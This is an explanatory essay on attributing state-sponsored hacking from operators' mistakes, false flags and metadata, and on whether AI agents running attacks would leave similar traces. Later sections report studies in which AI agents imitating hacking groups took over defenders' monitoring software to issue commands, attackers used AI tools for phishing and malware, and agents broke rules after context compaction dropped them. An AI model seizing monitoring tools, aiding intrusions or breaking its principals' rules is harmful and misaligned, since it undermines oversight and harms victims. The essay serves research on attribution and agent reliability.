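The affidavit doesn't show how often the group connected without a relay, because Shields uses "North Korean" both for direct connections and for connections that began at a North Korean address and went through a proxy. But he writes that the group sometimes used hijacked computers, sometimes a proxy and sometimes neither, so connecting directly was probably a careless habit rather than a few isolated lapses.

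### SandCat

The Russian security firm Kaspersky gave the name SandCat to a group it believes to be the State Security Service (SSS), Uzbekistan's intelligence agency and secret police. VICE's *Researchers Say They Uncovered Uzbekistan Hacking Operations Due to Spectacularly Bad OPSEC* reports the account that Kaspersky researcher Brian Bartholomew presented in 2019.

Kaspersky came across the group in October 2018, when it found malware called Chainshot on a victim's computer in the Middle East. Researchers had already seen it used by groups they attributed to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but this copy used servers they hadn't associated with either country.

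The group's developers had installed Kaspersky's antivirus software on the machines where they wrote malware, presumably to test whether it would detect their work. They ran it with a feature switched on that sends copies of suspicious files to Kaspersky for analysis, so each time they tested unfinished malware, Kaspersky received a copy. The group's suppliers sent exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on thumb drives, and the antivirus software scanned those too. Bartholomew thinks Kaspersky got one exploit before the group had used it.

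Kaspersky then traced the development machines' IP addresses to the domain itt.uz, whose 2008 registration record named "Military Unit 02616" in Tashkent. An Uzbek court case mentioned the same unit, which had examined electronic devices that SSS investigators seized from a defendant. The SSS's email domain also led to an IP address one number away from the one the development machines used.

Bartholomew "wrestled hard" with the possibility that the attribution couldn't be this easy. The age of the registration is a good reason to believe it, since anyone framing the SSS would have had to plant the military unit's name ten years in advance or get control of machines that were already on that network. The neighbouring addresses also suggest a link, because internet providers often assign a block of addresses to a single customer. If a provider instead assigned 10,000 addresses at random, only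 about one customer in 5,000 would be right next to the agency's mail server.

Outsiders can look up a domain registration, but they have to trust Kaspersky about what its antivirus program collected. Kaspersky also believed the exploits came from two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, but gave VICE no evidence. NSO said it doesn't make or license products like Chainshot. The claim about the SSS has much better support than the claim about its suppliers.

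A developer also put a screenshot of his own desktop in a malicious Word document he was testing, and Kaspersky's antivirus program collected the file. The screenshot showed Sharpa, an attack platform the group was still building, along with notes in Uzbek and the addresses of its test machines. Kaspersky hadn't known about those addresses, and when it searched its older records for them, it found more installations of the group's malware.

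The investigation identified an organisation but no individual. Kaspersky found four exploits for flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. When the makers fixed the flaws, the Saudi and Emirati government groups that used some of the same exploits lost them too.

Bartholomew blamed arrogance and inexperience. He said that groups in the region deny everything and "just don't care" about getting caught. An AI agent might well know more about antivirus products than these developers did. But an agent that had to find out whether some code would trigger an alarm could complete that task by installing the product, running the test and reporting the result, without checking where else the file had gone.

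### What IBM found on ITG18's server

A server can be open to the internet because someone configured it badly, or because an operator started a simple file-sharing program to move data and never stopped it. A visitor sees a list of folders and can download whatever is in them. Researchers routinely look for such lists on servers they already associate with an attacker.

In May 2020 researchers at IBM found an open server belonging to ITG18, their name for a suspected Iranian group that overlaps with the groups other firms call Charming Kitten and Phosphorus. Wikoff and Emerson's *New research exposes Iranian threat group operations* describes more than 40 gigabytes of videos and data uploaded to the server over three days, though IBM's later slides give the period as a week. The server had hosted several of the group's domains earlier that year, so IBM knew whose it was before opening any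 files.

The most unusual find was nearly five hours of video an operator had recorded of his own desktop, in clips of between two minutes and two hours. Five clips, with names like "Gmail.avi" and "Yahoo.avi", appear to be training material. In each, the operator copied a password from a text file, logged in to an email account and showed how to take its contacts, photos and stored files. He then connected the account to a program that lets one person monitor many mailboxes at once.

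Some of the accounts on screen belonged to fake personas the group had created. One profile included a phone number with Iran's country code, +98, and its inbox seemed to contain bounced emails to an Iranian-American philanthropist and possibly to two US State Department officials. Other videos showed the accounts of real victims, an enlisted member of the US Navy and an officer in the Greek navy. The operator tried their stolen passwords on at least 75 websites, from banks to pizza delivery, and moved on when a site also asked for a login code. He was careful to delete security warnings from the victims' inboxes, but he seems not to have considered that anyone else might notice him.

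IBM called the group "suspected Iranian" and judged that its targets matched Iran's strategic interests, but it named no government agency, company or individual behind ITG18. An early slide in *The Kitten that Charmed Me*, Emerson and Wikoff's 2021 presentation of the research, read "This is not an attribution talk". The phone number is some evidence for Iran, though it could have been made up, and as with DOTA's Shanghai number, only the phone company could identify who held it.

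The server therefore revealed a lot about how the group worked but little about who was in it. The training videos suggest that the group was large, because a team that records them probably has new people to train, and the copying and pasting they show was slow work. The 2021 slides suggest that each operator may have had their own server, which would give each of them a separate chance to leave something open.

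The group kept leaving stolen data on open servers after IBM's first report. In *Itg18*, Wikoff, Emerson and Gao reported finding roughly 120 gigabytes taken from about 20 people, most of them connected with Iran's reformist movement. IBM had seen almost two terabytes of stolen data on the group's public servers since 2018, about 50 times as much as in the May 2020 find.

The most likely reason for the repetition is that exposure did the group little harm, so it had little reason to slow down its staff with stricter rules. In March 2019 Microsoft won control of 99 of the group's domains through a court. Three weeks after losing one of them, the group was using the same name with one letter missing and a different ending. Wikoff and colleagues expected the group to carry on despite public reporting.

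### An open server in 2026

Russian hackers made the same mistake more recently. In January 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found an open folder on a rented server in Arizona. *Operation Roundish*, the firm's report, lists 61 files, including tools for breaking into webmail and a history of the commands an operator had typed. One command contacted the mail server of Ukraine's State Migration Service.

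Ctrl-Alt-Intel, a group of British and American researchers, then found a second open folder on the same server and described it in *FancyBear Exposed* (2026). The folder held more than 2,800 stolen emails and over 240 sets of login details, according to VPN Central's *Fancy Bear server exposure reveals stolen credentials*. Reuters also reviewed the data. Its article in The Straits Times, *Russia-linked hackers compromised scores of Ukrainian prosecutors’ e-mail accounts, data shows*, reports that the hackers got into at least 284 inboxes between September 2024 and March 2026. More than 170 of these belonged to Ukrainian prosecutors and investigators. The hackers had exposed the data themselves, and no insider or rival hacker was involved in the discovery.

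According to the news aggregator HEAL Security, the hackers kept using the server for more than 500 days after Ukraine's national cyber response team publicly linked it in September 2024 to Fancy Bear, another name for APT28. Hunt.io's database also connected the server's main domain with an earlier Russian campaign against Ukraine. Anyone who found the open folder could therefore identify a suspect by looking up the server's address.

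Researchers still disagree about which group it was. Hunt.io attributes it with "medium-high confidence" to APT28, which Western governments identify with the GRU. It claims 14 overlaps in technique with an earlier campaign documented by the security firm ESET, but its own comparison marks four of them as new, with no counterpart in ESET's account. The other ten might mean the same operators or just the same developer, and *Operation Roundish* itself refers to shared development.

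Reuters asked two outside researchers to review Ctrl-Alt-Intel's work. Matthieu Faou of ESET, whose earlier findings had been used for comparison, agreed that the hackers were tied to Moscow but could not verify that they were Fancy Bear. Feike Hacquebord of TrendAI also saw a tie to Moscow but disputed that Fancy Bear was involved. Thousands of stolen emails and a record of the operator's commands were enough for all the researchers to agree on the country, but not on the group.

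In late July 2026 the security firm Group-IB found another open server, in Latvia, with more than 14 months of command history from a Russian-speaking hacker it called DarkLunnen. The targets included Ukrainian drone makers, and the last command was from the day Group-IB found the server. IntelFusions' *Exposed server spills hacker's 14 months of attacks* (2026) reports that Group-IB downloaded 35 of the 457 files before the folder went offline. Group-IB could not connect the hacker to a known group, a nationality or a state. Many of its findings rest on typed commands, which show what the hacker tried but not always whether it worked.

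Servers like these contain an operator's work, and a name turns up only if something from elsewhere has got mixed in. That could change when AI agents do the work. An agent has the same reason as a person to open a file server, which is often the quickest way to move data between machines, and at least one agent working for an attacker has already done so. Besides the typed commands that a command history contains, an agent's session log can include its operator's instructions in the operator's own words.

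## Language, working hours and planted clues

An operator who leaves no name or network address may still leave signs of where they work. A language artifact is a sign of the language someone works in, such as a keyboard setting, the language code stored in a program file, a spelling mistake or a comment in the code (a note for programmers that the computer ignores). A timing artifact is a record of when someone built a program or was active on a network.

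Software records many of these clues automatically. The tools that build a Windows program write the date and time into the finished file, and often a code for the language of the programmer's computer. Remote Desktop also passed on the keyboard settings of APT1's operators automatically.

A language or time zone doesn't normally identify a person, because millions of people share it. Regular office hours are slightly more informative, since they suggest a job and therefore an employer, but identifying the person would still take other records, such as the employer's.

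### APT28's office hours

FireEye's *APT28*, a 2014 report on the Russian group of that name, relies on both kinds of evidence. FireEye had 140 samples of the group's malware, with build dates from mid-2007 to September 2014. More than 96% had a build date between Monday and Friday, and more than 89% had a build time between 8 am and 6 pm in UTC+4, which FireEye gives as the time zone of Moscow and St Petersburg. If the developers had worked evenly around the clock all week, about 71% of the builds would have fallen on weekdays and 42% within those ten hours. (Moscow kept UTC+3 in the winters before 2011, but that only moves some of the builds an hour earlier.)

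FireEye also found language codes in 103 samples. The code was Russian in 59 of them (57%), US English in 27, neutral in 16 and British English in one. The Russian codes appeared from late 2007 to late 2013, and FireEye inferred that the developers had made no effort to hide them.

These figures fit Moscow, but they also fit other places. Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates are all in UTC+4. The Emirates had a Friday and Saturday weekend in those years, so they match the working week less well. The other three worked Monday to Friday and have many Russian speakers, but the group's targets make them much less likely than Russia. Those targets included Georgian ministries and the Armenian military, as well as NATO and governments in Eastern Europe. FireEye needed the targets as well as the time zone to infer which government was responsible. It concluded that the Russian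 government was the most likely sponsor, but admitted that it could not name a building, persona or agency.

The pattern also depends on having many samples. FireEye lists six versions of one program from 2014, and four of them have build times between 7 and 9 pm Moscow time, perhaps because one developer was working late. An analyst with only those six files would not have seen the office-hours pattern.

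### Lazarus's bad Russian

In early 2017, hackers infected computers at Polish banks through the website of Poland's financial regulator. Security firms recognised the malware as the work of Lazarus, the North Korean group that had attacked Sony. But one of the group's backdoors (programs that let an intruder control a machine remotely) used Russian words written in Latin letters as commands.

*Experts at BAE Systems found false flags in the Lazarus malware* (Paganini, 2017) reproduces an analysis by the British firm BAE Systems, which thought that five of the Russian words in the malware had probably come from an online translator. All five lack the soft sign that ends most Russian infinitives, and two also use the wrong form of the verb. For "exit", the malware's author wrote "vykhodit" where BAE would have expected "vyiti".

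The missing sign is weak evidence because Russian speakers often drop it when they type in Latin letters, and it is the only mistake in three of the five words. The wrong verbs are better evidence, and so is the reaction of Russian speakers. Kaspersky's *Lazarus Under the Hood* calls the words "a very cheap imitation" that native Russian-speaking developers quickly found odd, and Kaspersky, as a Russian firm, had many such developers.

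Bad Russian shows that the author wasn't a native speaker, but not that they meant to deceive anyone. Recorded Future's *North Korea Targeted South Korean Cryptocurrency Users and Exchange* describes a later Lazarus campaign whose code contained three Chinese words. Two made sense in context, but "yinzi" (factor or money) did not. The explanations Recorded Future considered were a false flag, obscure slang, a Chinese supplier and a developer with limited Chinese. In the Polish case a false flag is the most likely explanation, since somebody who didn't speak Russian had little other reason to look up Russian verbs. It achieved little, because Kaspersky traced the same attack to a repackaged version of a backdoor it had already found at a bank in South East Asia.

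Lazarus's exploit code also contained Russian, which was much more convincing than the Russian in its backdoor. It included "chainik", literally "teapot" but slang for a clueless user, and "BabaLena", or Granny Lena. CyberScoop reported that these words also came from somebody who didn't know Russian, but Kaspersky made that criticism only of the backdoor. The exploit closely resembled one from Magnitude, a toolkit that criminals use, so the Russian may well have been there before Lazarus got the code. Kaspersky still counts it as part of the deception. If Lazarus did choose the code for its Russian, the borrowed slang was a better false flag than the Russian it wrote itself.

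### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

The malware Olympic Destroyer disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Its file-wiping component contained a clue that seemed to point directly to Lazarus.

The clue was in the Rich header, a hidden list that Microsoft's build tools add to most Windows programs. It records which tools made the program and how many pieces each contributed. Microsoft has never documented it, and few programmers know it exists. According to Security Affairs, the header in the wiper exactly matched known Lazarus malware and no other file, clean or malicious, that Kaspersky had seen.

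Kaspersky's researchers explained on Securelist, the firm's research site, how they found that the header was a fake that someone had copied from Lazarus malware. It listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out, and its startup code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, its header was completely different.

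The Lazarus file with the matching header was the wiping tool used in the Bangladesh Bank theft. *Lazarus Under the Hood* had listed that file in 2017, so the file and its link to Lazarus were already public.

Kaspersky also found a second copy of the wiper, which somebody in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on 9 February 2018. Its build time was 10:42 that morning, less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. This copy shut computers down without a delay, and its header looked genuine. The researchers think the attackers built it in a hurry and forgot to add the forgery. The build time could also be false, but the genuine header is hard to explain any other way.

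Exposing the forgery removed a reason to blame Lazarus but did not show who was responsible. ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018) reports that US intelligence sources were already blaming Russian military spies posing as North Koreans. Kaspersky considered the question open, but noted that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company that APT28 had also used, though a shared VPN service is weak evidence. The United States later charged six GRU officers in the Sandworm case, including over Olympic Destroyer. If those charges are right, Kaspersky's APT28 lead pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit.

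### How a forgery changes the value of a clue

An investigator can weigh a clue by comparing how often it would appear if the suspect were guilty with how often it would appear if someone else were. Suppose 60% of a Russian group's files have Russian language codes, and 1% of other groups' files have them by accident. A file from the Russian group is then 60 times as likely to have a Russian code as a file from another group.

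If one in ten of the other groups plants Russian codes on purpose, the share of their files with a Russian code rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.9%, and the ratio drops from 60 to about 5.5. A clue that appears less often by accident would barely help, because forgeries account for nearly all of the Russian codes in the other groups' files. Even if none appeared by accident, the ratio would only be 6.

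A clue is more reliable when it is hard to fake and the hackers don't know they left it. Guccifer 2.0's claim to be Romanian was almost useless as evidence because anyone can claim a nationality. The Rich header should have been strong evidence because so few people would think of forging it, but researchers had been giving talks about it since at least 2016. Whenever a security firm explains how it recognised a group, other groups can learn what to imitate.

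Olympic Destroyer's forgers knew about the header but didn't make the rest of the file match it. Planted clues are generally hard to get right because an investigator can expose the forgery by finding a single related detail that doesn't fit, including one the forger had never heard of.

### What happens when a model writes the text

A model would probably not have made Lazarus's mistakes with Russian verbs. It can also hide the mistakes of an operator who writes in a second language, and researchers have measured how well it does this.

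In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) took 450 short English essays by learners with nine different native languages. They removed names and places, edited the essays to different degrees and asked the model GPT-4o to identify each writer's native language. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

| Editing | Correct identifications |
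| --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% |
| A human expert fixed only clear errors | 85.1% |
| Specialised software fixed only clear errors | 84.2% |
| A chatbot corrected the grammar | 64.9% |
| A chatbot rewrote the essay | 28.7% |

Fixing the errors made little difference, so most of the evidence must have been in the writers' phrasing. Rewriting the text removed much of that evidence. When GPT-4o could no longer identify the writer's language, it often answered Spanish, while Qwen3.6-Plus tended to answer Chinese. An analyst who gave a rewritten phishing email to one of these models could therefore get the name of a country that depended more on the model than on the writer.

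These were learners' essays that a chatbot edited once, and a hacker might edit more or less. Evidence from published writing is more mixed. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tests how well a model identifies authors' first languages in academic papers from before neural networks, from between neural networks and large language models, and from after large language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for Japanese authors fell from 0.76 to 0.55 and then to 0.46, so most of the drop came before chatbots, perhaps because of machine translation. For Chinese authors it fell from 0.88 to 0.82 and then rose to 0.87.

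*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) warns that methods which work under controlled conditions can fail on documents that a person and a model wrote together. Investigators will probably see such documents most often. A model's writing also has its own style, but this is evidence about the model, not the operator's country.

### Cheaper imitation

Models also make it easier to imitate another group's code. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues tested whether a model could build malware from a security firm's published description of it. heise online's *Vibe malware* reports that the copy resembled the original in every published detail. Flores and colleagues found that an expert still had to finish the code, and they argue that such copies make attribution harder but don't defeat careful analysis. That seems right as long as investigators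 keep some details unpublished.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five state groups, including APT28 and Lazarus, in simulated networks. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions based on its group's page in a public catalogue of hacking techniques. In the ten experiments where the agents took over the network, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used were listed on their group's page. Balassone and colleagues conclude that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

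The percentages are less impressive than they sound, because many groups share common techniques and an agent that wasn't imitating anyone might also have scored fairly well. In eight of the ten experiments, the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to send commands, a technique that wasn't in any of the profiles. An analyst who saw five supposedly different groups all do this would have good reason to suspect one author.

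*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise expects fewer human clues and easier false flags as AI does more of the work. But it says that motives, money trails and the ownership of servers would remain as evidence, and that AI may also find similarities between attacks that human analysts miss.

### The language of the instructions

An operator still has to tell the model what to do, and most people find that easiest in their own language. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of banned ChatGPT accounts whose users worked in Chinese and asked for phishing emails in English, Japanese, and simplified and traditional Chinese. OpenAI thought the users benefited from "likely fewer language errors". Fewer errors would give the recipient of an English email less evidence of the sender's native language, but OpenAI could still see that the users worked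 in Chinese.

The activity overlapped with a group that the security firm Volexity had studied from the victims' side. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that some of the group's emails mixed English, Mandarin and German in a single message, a mistake that people writing in a second language rarely make. Volexity also found signs of Simplified Chinese on the systems where the group developed its malware, so using a model for the emails hadn't removed the language evidence elsewhere.

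Language clues can also remain in an agent's working files. In December 2025 the security firm Check Point found a sophisticated piece of Linux malware called VoidLink, which it at first attributed to a team of developers with links to China. The developer had left a folder open on a server. It contained instructions and plans in Chinese, many of them generated by an AI coding tool. The plans divided the work among three teams over up to 30 weeks.

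Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that the teams probably never existed. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December described a working program of more than 88,000 lines. One person using an AI agent most likely wrote it. The language evidence still suggested a Chinese speaker, but Check Point had misjudged the size of the organisation from the amount and quality of the work, and only the dates revealed the mistake. Check Point didn't tie the developer to any government.

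Chinese text in an agent's files is weaker evidence of origin than it would have been in 2014, since anyone can ask a model to write its plans in Chinese. The VoidLink files are fairly convincing because the developer seems to have exposed them by accident. An impostor could stage such an accident, but would need a whole project's worth of consistent files, which models are also good at producing.

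Working hours may similarly remain a useful clue. An agent can run all night, but its operator has to be awake to give it new instructions, so the times of the instructions could still show a working day when the times of the commands don't. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes an open server that Hunt.io found in June 2026, with notes in Simplified Chinese and logs from AI agents that had attacked government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. Hunt.io considered the activity consistent with hackers based in China but didn't name a group. The agents' logs run from Monday 8 June to Friday 12 June. Any five consecutive days have a one in seven chance of running from Monday to Friday, so a single week is weak evidence compared with the seven years of build times that FireEye had.

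## Whether the mistakes come from being human

An AI agent has no private email to check during a break-in and no friends to impress with its malware. That suggests an argument for thinking agents would leave investigators much less to work with:

1. The mistakes that expose hacking groups come from fatigue, vanity, habit and private life.
2. An AI agent has none of these.
3. An AI agent would therefore not make the mistakes.

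The conclusion follows only if the first premise covers every cause of the mistakes. An operator may reuse a server both because he is tired and because a new one costs money, and an agent doing the same job would remove only the first cause. The second premise must also rule out anything in agents that has the same effect as fatigue or habit, because a website's log looks the same whether a person or an agent connected without the VPN.

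### Evidence for the human explanation

The clearest evidence of mistakes that come from operators' private lives is *Hackers Are Humans Too* (2017), a set of leaked slides from Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment. The slides are about Russian state hackers whom the agency called MAKERSMARK. The group had a system for hiding where its attacks came from, but its operators also used it for personal email and the Russian social network Vkontakte. The agency described the system as "designed by geniuses" and "implemented by morons". The Intercept (2017), which published the slides, reported that they date from 2011 at the earliest and that the agency said they no longer reflected current reality.

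Private life must explain the personal email, but the slides also list misuse that was part of the operators' work, and an AI agent could do the same. The operators used the hard-to-trace system to run control servers (the machines that send commands to malware), test new malware and collect stolen data, all of which made the system easier to trace.

The Canadian agency also expected a hacking programme's opsec to improve as the programme matured. Rid and Buchanan similarly suggest, as a rule of thumb, that bureaucratic organisations with experienced operators and standard procedures make fewer mistakes than lone activists. Both groups are human, so being human can't explain why one makes fewer mistakes than the other.

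Tomer Bar, a researcher at the security firm SafeBreach, started his research from the assumptions that attackers are human and prone to mistakes, that they won't necessarily fix known holes even after a takedown or a leak, and that researchers can learn a lot from those holes (SafeBreach, *OopSec*, 2022). *OopsSec*, the TROOPERS conference's summary of his 2023 talk, describes a search through campaigns from the Palestinian Authority, Turkey, Iran, Russia, China and North Korea.

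One of the groups, BadPatch, has spied on Windows and Android users since 2012, and Bar places it in Gaza. In 2017 the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that visitors to its control server could skip the login page and see stolen data. Five years later Bar found that all of its control servers were vulnerable, and one folder held data from about 7,800 victims. According to Bar's *OopsSec*, the slides for the 2023 talk, the group changed its web address and moved to a server in Amsterdam three weeks after he presented his findings at the hacker conference DEF CON. It also closed the open folder, but it kept the same encryption password and the same predictable file names, so a visitor could still guess where the files were.

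In June 2021, a server run by the Chinese group Sharp Panda displayed a list of its files, including one with victims' data. By January 2022 the list was gone, but the group was still writing the data to a file with the same name, so anyone who remembered the name could download it.

Bar declares all three assumptions confirmed in his slides. He has good evidence that these groups left known holes open, but much less about why. All his subjects were human, so he had nothing to compare them with, and a search for mistakes will mostly turn up groups that made some. He says in one of his last slides that the same mistakes appear on ten million legitimate websites. Humans run those sites too, but so many people repeating the same few errors suggests that the software and the way people learn to use it are partly to blame.

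### Infy, the disciplined exception

Bar credits Infy, an Iranian group active since at least 2007, with "the best opsec". Its early malware contained a fixed list of addresses for its control servers. Palo Alto Networks took over those addresses and cut the group off from its victims. Bar dates this to 2015, but the firm dates it to 2016.

The group's next malware, Foudre, looked for its control servers at 101 new addresses every week and checked a digital signature before accepting a server. Palo Alto Networks concluded in *Prince of Persia* (2017) that the group had learned from the takedown. Bar writes that for about five years afterwards researchers could neither read the stolen files nor shut the operation down.

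In 2022 Bar got in through the transfer of stolen files from the server to Iran, which the new protections didn't cover. The operators used a script with a guessable password for the transfer, and his team downloaded everything the malware had stolen over four months.

Infy had fixed the weakness that made it lose its victims, but left another that had so far done it no harm. Bar reports no comparable loss for BadPatch, which mostly suffered bad publicity. People who respond to losses and ignore embarrassment would behave this way, but a well-rested and perfectly rational organisation would too.

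SafeBreach has kept gaining access to Infy's operations despite the group's changes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Infy replaced the control servers for every version of Foudre around the turn of the year. SafeBreach still extracted all the messages, going back to February 2025, from a private Telegram group the hackers used to collect stolen data.

### Other causes of the same mistakes

Money explains much of the reuse. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) points out that control servers are costly and hard to maintain, and that even well-funded groups tend to reuse them. The trade magazine SC Media calls the rules for not getting caught "simple, but expensive". Its example is Hangover, an operation that apparently worked for several clients at once and mixed their attacks together, so that when researchers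 uncovered one, the others were exposed too. An agent might set up new servers for less than a person would charge, but somebody would still have to pay for the servers themselves.

Software defaults are a different problem, because the operator may never make a decision about them. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade describe the debug path, a line that programming tools can leave in a finished program to record which folder it came from. Folder names often include the programmer's username. This can happen even when nobody is tired, and it will continue until somebody changes the setting. FireEye found Russian language codes in APT28's malware over six years, which looks much more like a setting than a lapse.

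Every operation also needs outside connections, because attackers have to collect what they steal. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade write that attackers almost always hide these connections but often slip up. Infy's file transfers were one example. Outside connections can sometimes reveal a group even when it makes no mistake. Infy stopped maintaining its servers on 8 January 2026, the day Iran shut down its internet, and set up new ones on 26 January, a day before the government relaxed the restrictions. SafeBreach took this as evidence that the state was behind the group. An AI agent running on a computer in Iran would probably have stopped maintaining the servers on the same day.

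Finally, many state hackers have little to fear. In *Here’s How Hostile States Are Hiding Behind ‘Independent’ Hackers*, Maurer (2018) argues that attackers "can afford to be sloppy" while they are beyond the reach of American agencies. He expected that slightly harsher penalties would only make them put more effort into hiding. Infy's response to losing its servers fits that prediction. An agent has no prison sentence to fear, but the person who instructs it decides how much care to demand, and that person may be as safe as before.

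These causes overlap. The trade publication SecurityWeek lists showing off in online forums, a form of vanity, among attackers' mistakes, but it also blames the pursuit of repeatable, profitable procedures. Another SecurityWeek article calls Guccifer 2.0's failure to turn on a VPN an easy mistake to make if the operator manages the VPN by hand. People forget such steps, but an ordinary script that turned on the VPN would have helped as much as an AI agent would have.

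The first premise is therefore true of malware signatures and personal email, but at best half true of reused servers, open folders and revealing metadata. An agent with no human weaknesses could still make the last three mistakes.

### How an agent loses its instructions

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Programmers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction that isn't also in a file, the agent no longer has it.

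*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one test, agents had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules: they could not copy the original, base their version on it or use the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the harness's instructions were to keep any lasting constraints.

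The same researchers looked at 269 instructions that people gave coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Most opsec rules are the kinds of instructions that got lost. An agent can lose a rule about how to work, such as "connect only through the relay," and one about what to leave alone, such as "don't touch the accounts from the other job," and still complete the break-in.

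An agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. In the software test, agents had started cheating before the first summary, so Salle and colleagues couldn't attribute the cheating to lost rules. Chen (2026) tested the connection more directly in *Governance Decay* by giving seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asking for something that would break it. No model broke a rule while the rule was still in its context, but after compaction the models broke the rules 30% of the time. Chen used deliberately short summaries, so the rate may be lower in ordinary harnesses.

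Chen also found that rules specific to one organisation suffered far more than general norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow without being told. A hacking group's opsec rules are probably more like the organisation-specific ones, since AI companies don't train models to keep hackers anonymous. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that an agent that loses such a rule may disclose information the user told it to withhold.

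A person who forgets to turn on the VPN still wants to avoid being caught, so he may notice the mistake a minute later. If an agent's only reason to use the relay was one sentence at the start of the job, and it loses track of that instruction, it has no other reason to correct the mistake.

Newer models may lose fewer rules when they summarize. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Age may not explain the difference, though, because the two models come from different companies and differ in other ways.

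### Habits and side effects

Models also pick up habits from training. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models all produce weak passwords that look strong, and that coding agents sometimes use such passwords without the developer asking for them. According to TechSpot, when Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for 50 passwords, only 30 were different and one appeared 18 times.

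If that rate held, two servers that an agent set up separately would both have this password about 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36). APT1's DOTA also reused a password, and that reuse was evidence about him in particular. But the model's most common password could appear on servers belonging to two unrelated attackers, and an investigator who treated it as a link would wrongly connect their operations.

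AI agents may also repeat themselves when they invent identities. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) finds that models keep giving characters the same names, and that some models do so across languages. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) traces models' habits in choosing numbers to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. An agent that had to make up 20 fake customers to rent 20 servers might give several of them the same name.

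Evidence about side effects is less direct. Salle and colleagues suspect that summaries keep what the model needs to continue and can lose a rule because it is "not necessarily needed to continue, only to continue correctly". An agent could make a similar mistake without any summary, since leaving a file server open doesn't count against the result unless somebody said it should. But these experiments involved programming and office work, and none measured whether an agent kept an attacker hidden.

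The second premise holds for fatigue and private life, and probably for vanity, but not for habit. It also leaves out the ways an agent can lose or ignore an instruction without getting tired.

### The arithmetic of repeated chances

An agent could be much more careful than a person and still be more likely to slip, because it does so much more. The earlier formula for VPN failures works for any kind of slip: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a slip in each of n independent actions. Nobody has measured p for people or agents, so the rates here are only illustrative:

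| Operator | Slip rate | Actions | Chance of at least one slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 39% |
| Agent | 1 in 10,000 | 17,600 | 83% |

The 17,600 figure is roughly the number of actions in one of the agent break-ins described later. This agent's slip rate is a tenth of the person's, but it takes 35 times as many actions. Its slip rate would have to be about 1 in 35,000 to bring its risk down to 39%.

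Most actions can't expose anyone. Listing the files in a folder on the victim's machine, for example, reveals nothing about the attacker that the break-in hadn't already. If only one action in 20 carried any risk, the agent would have 880 risky actions and an 8% chance of a slip, while the person would have 25 and a chance of about 2.5%. Both chances are much lower, but the agent is still more likely to slip.

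### When the slips aren't independent

The bigger problem with this calculation is that it assumes slips are independent. Suppose one harness in ten has a fault, such as a tool that bypasses the relay, and an agent using it slips once in every 1,000 actions, while agents in the other nine never slip. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but an attacker's chance of at least one slip in 17,600 actions falls from 83% to about 10%. An attacker with the faulty harness would slip about 18 times.

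Copies of one model also tend to go wrong together. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions needing a rough numerical estimate, and collected about 2.5 million answers. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. With a correlation of ρ, N answers are worth as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 answers from the same model are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

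Suppose an attacker runs 100 operations, each with a 39% chance of a slip. If the slips are independent, about 39 operations will contain one, and the chance that none will is close to zero. If all the agents slip together or not at all, there is a 39% chance that every operation contains a slip and a 61% chance that none does. The average is 39 in both cases, but in the second, an investigator who found the slip in one operation would know what to look for in the other 99.

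Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies erred together because the same questions misled all of them. Apart from that shared error, the copies' errors on any one question were unrelated. Copies may therefore make the same mistake when they face the same situation, but may not when they work on different networks with different tools. The copies in the study were also estimating quantities, which is a very different task from hiding a server.

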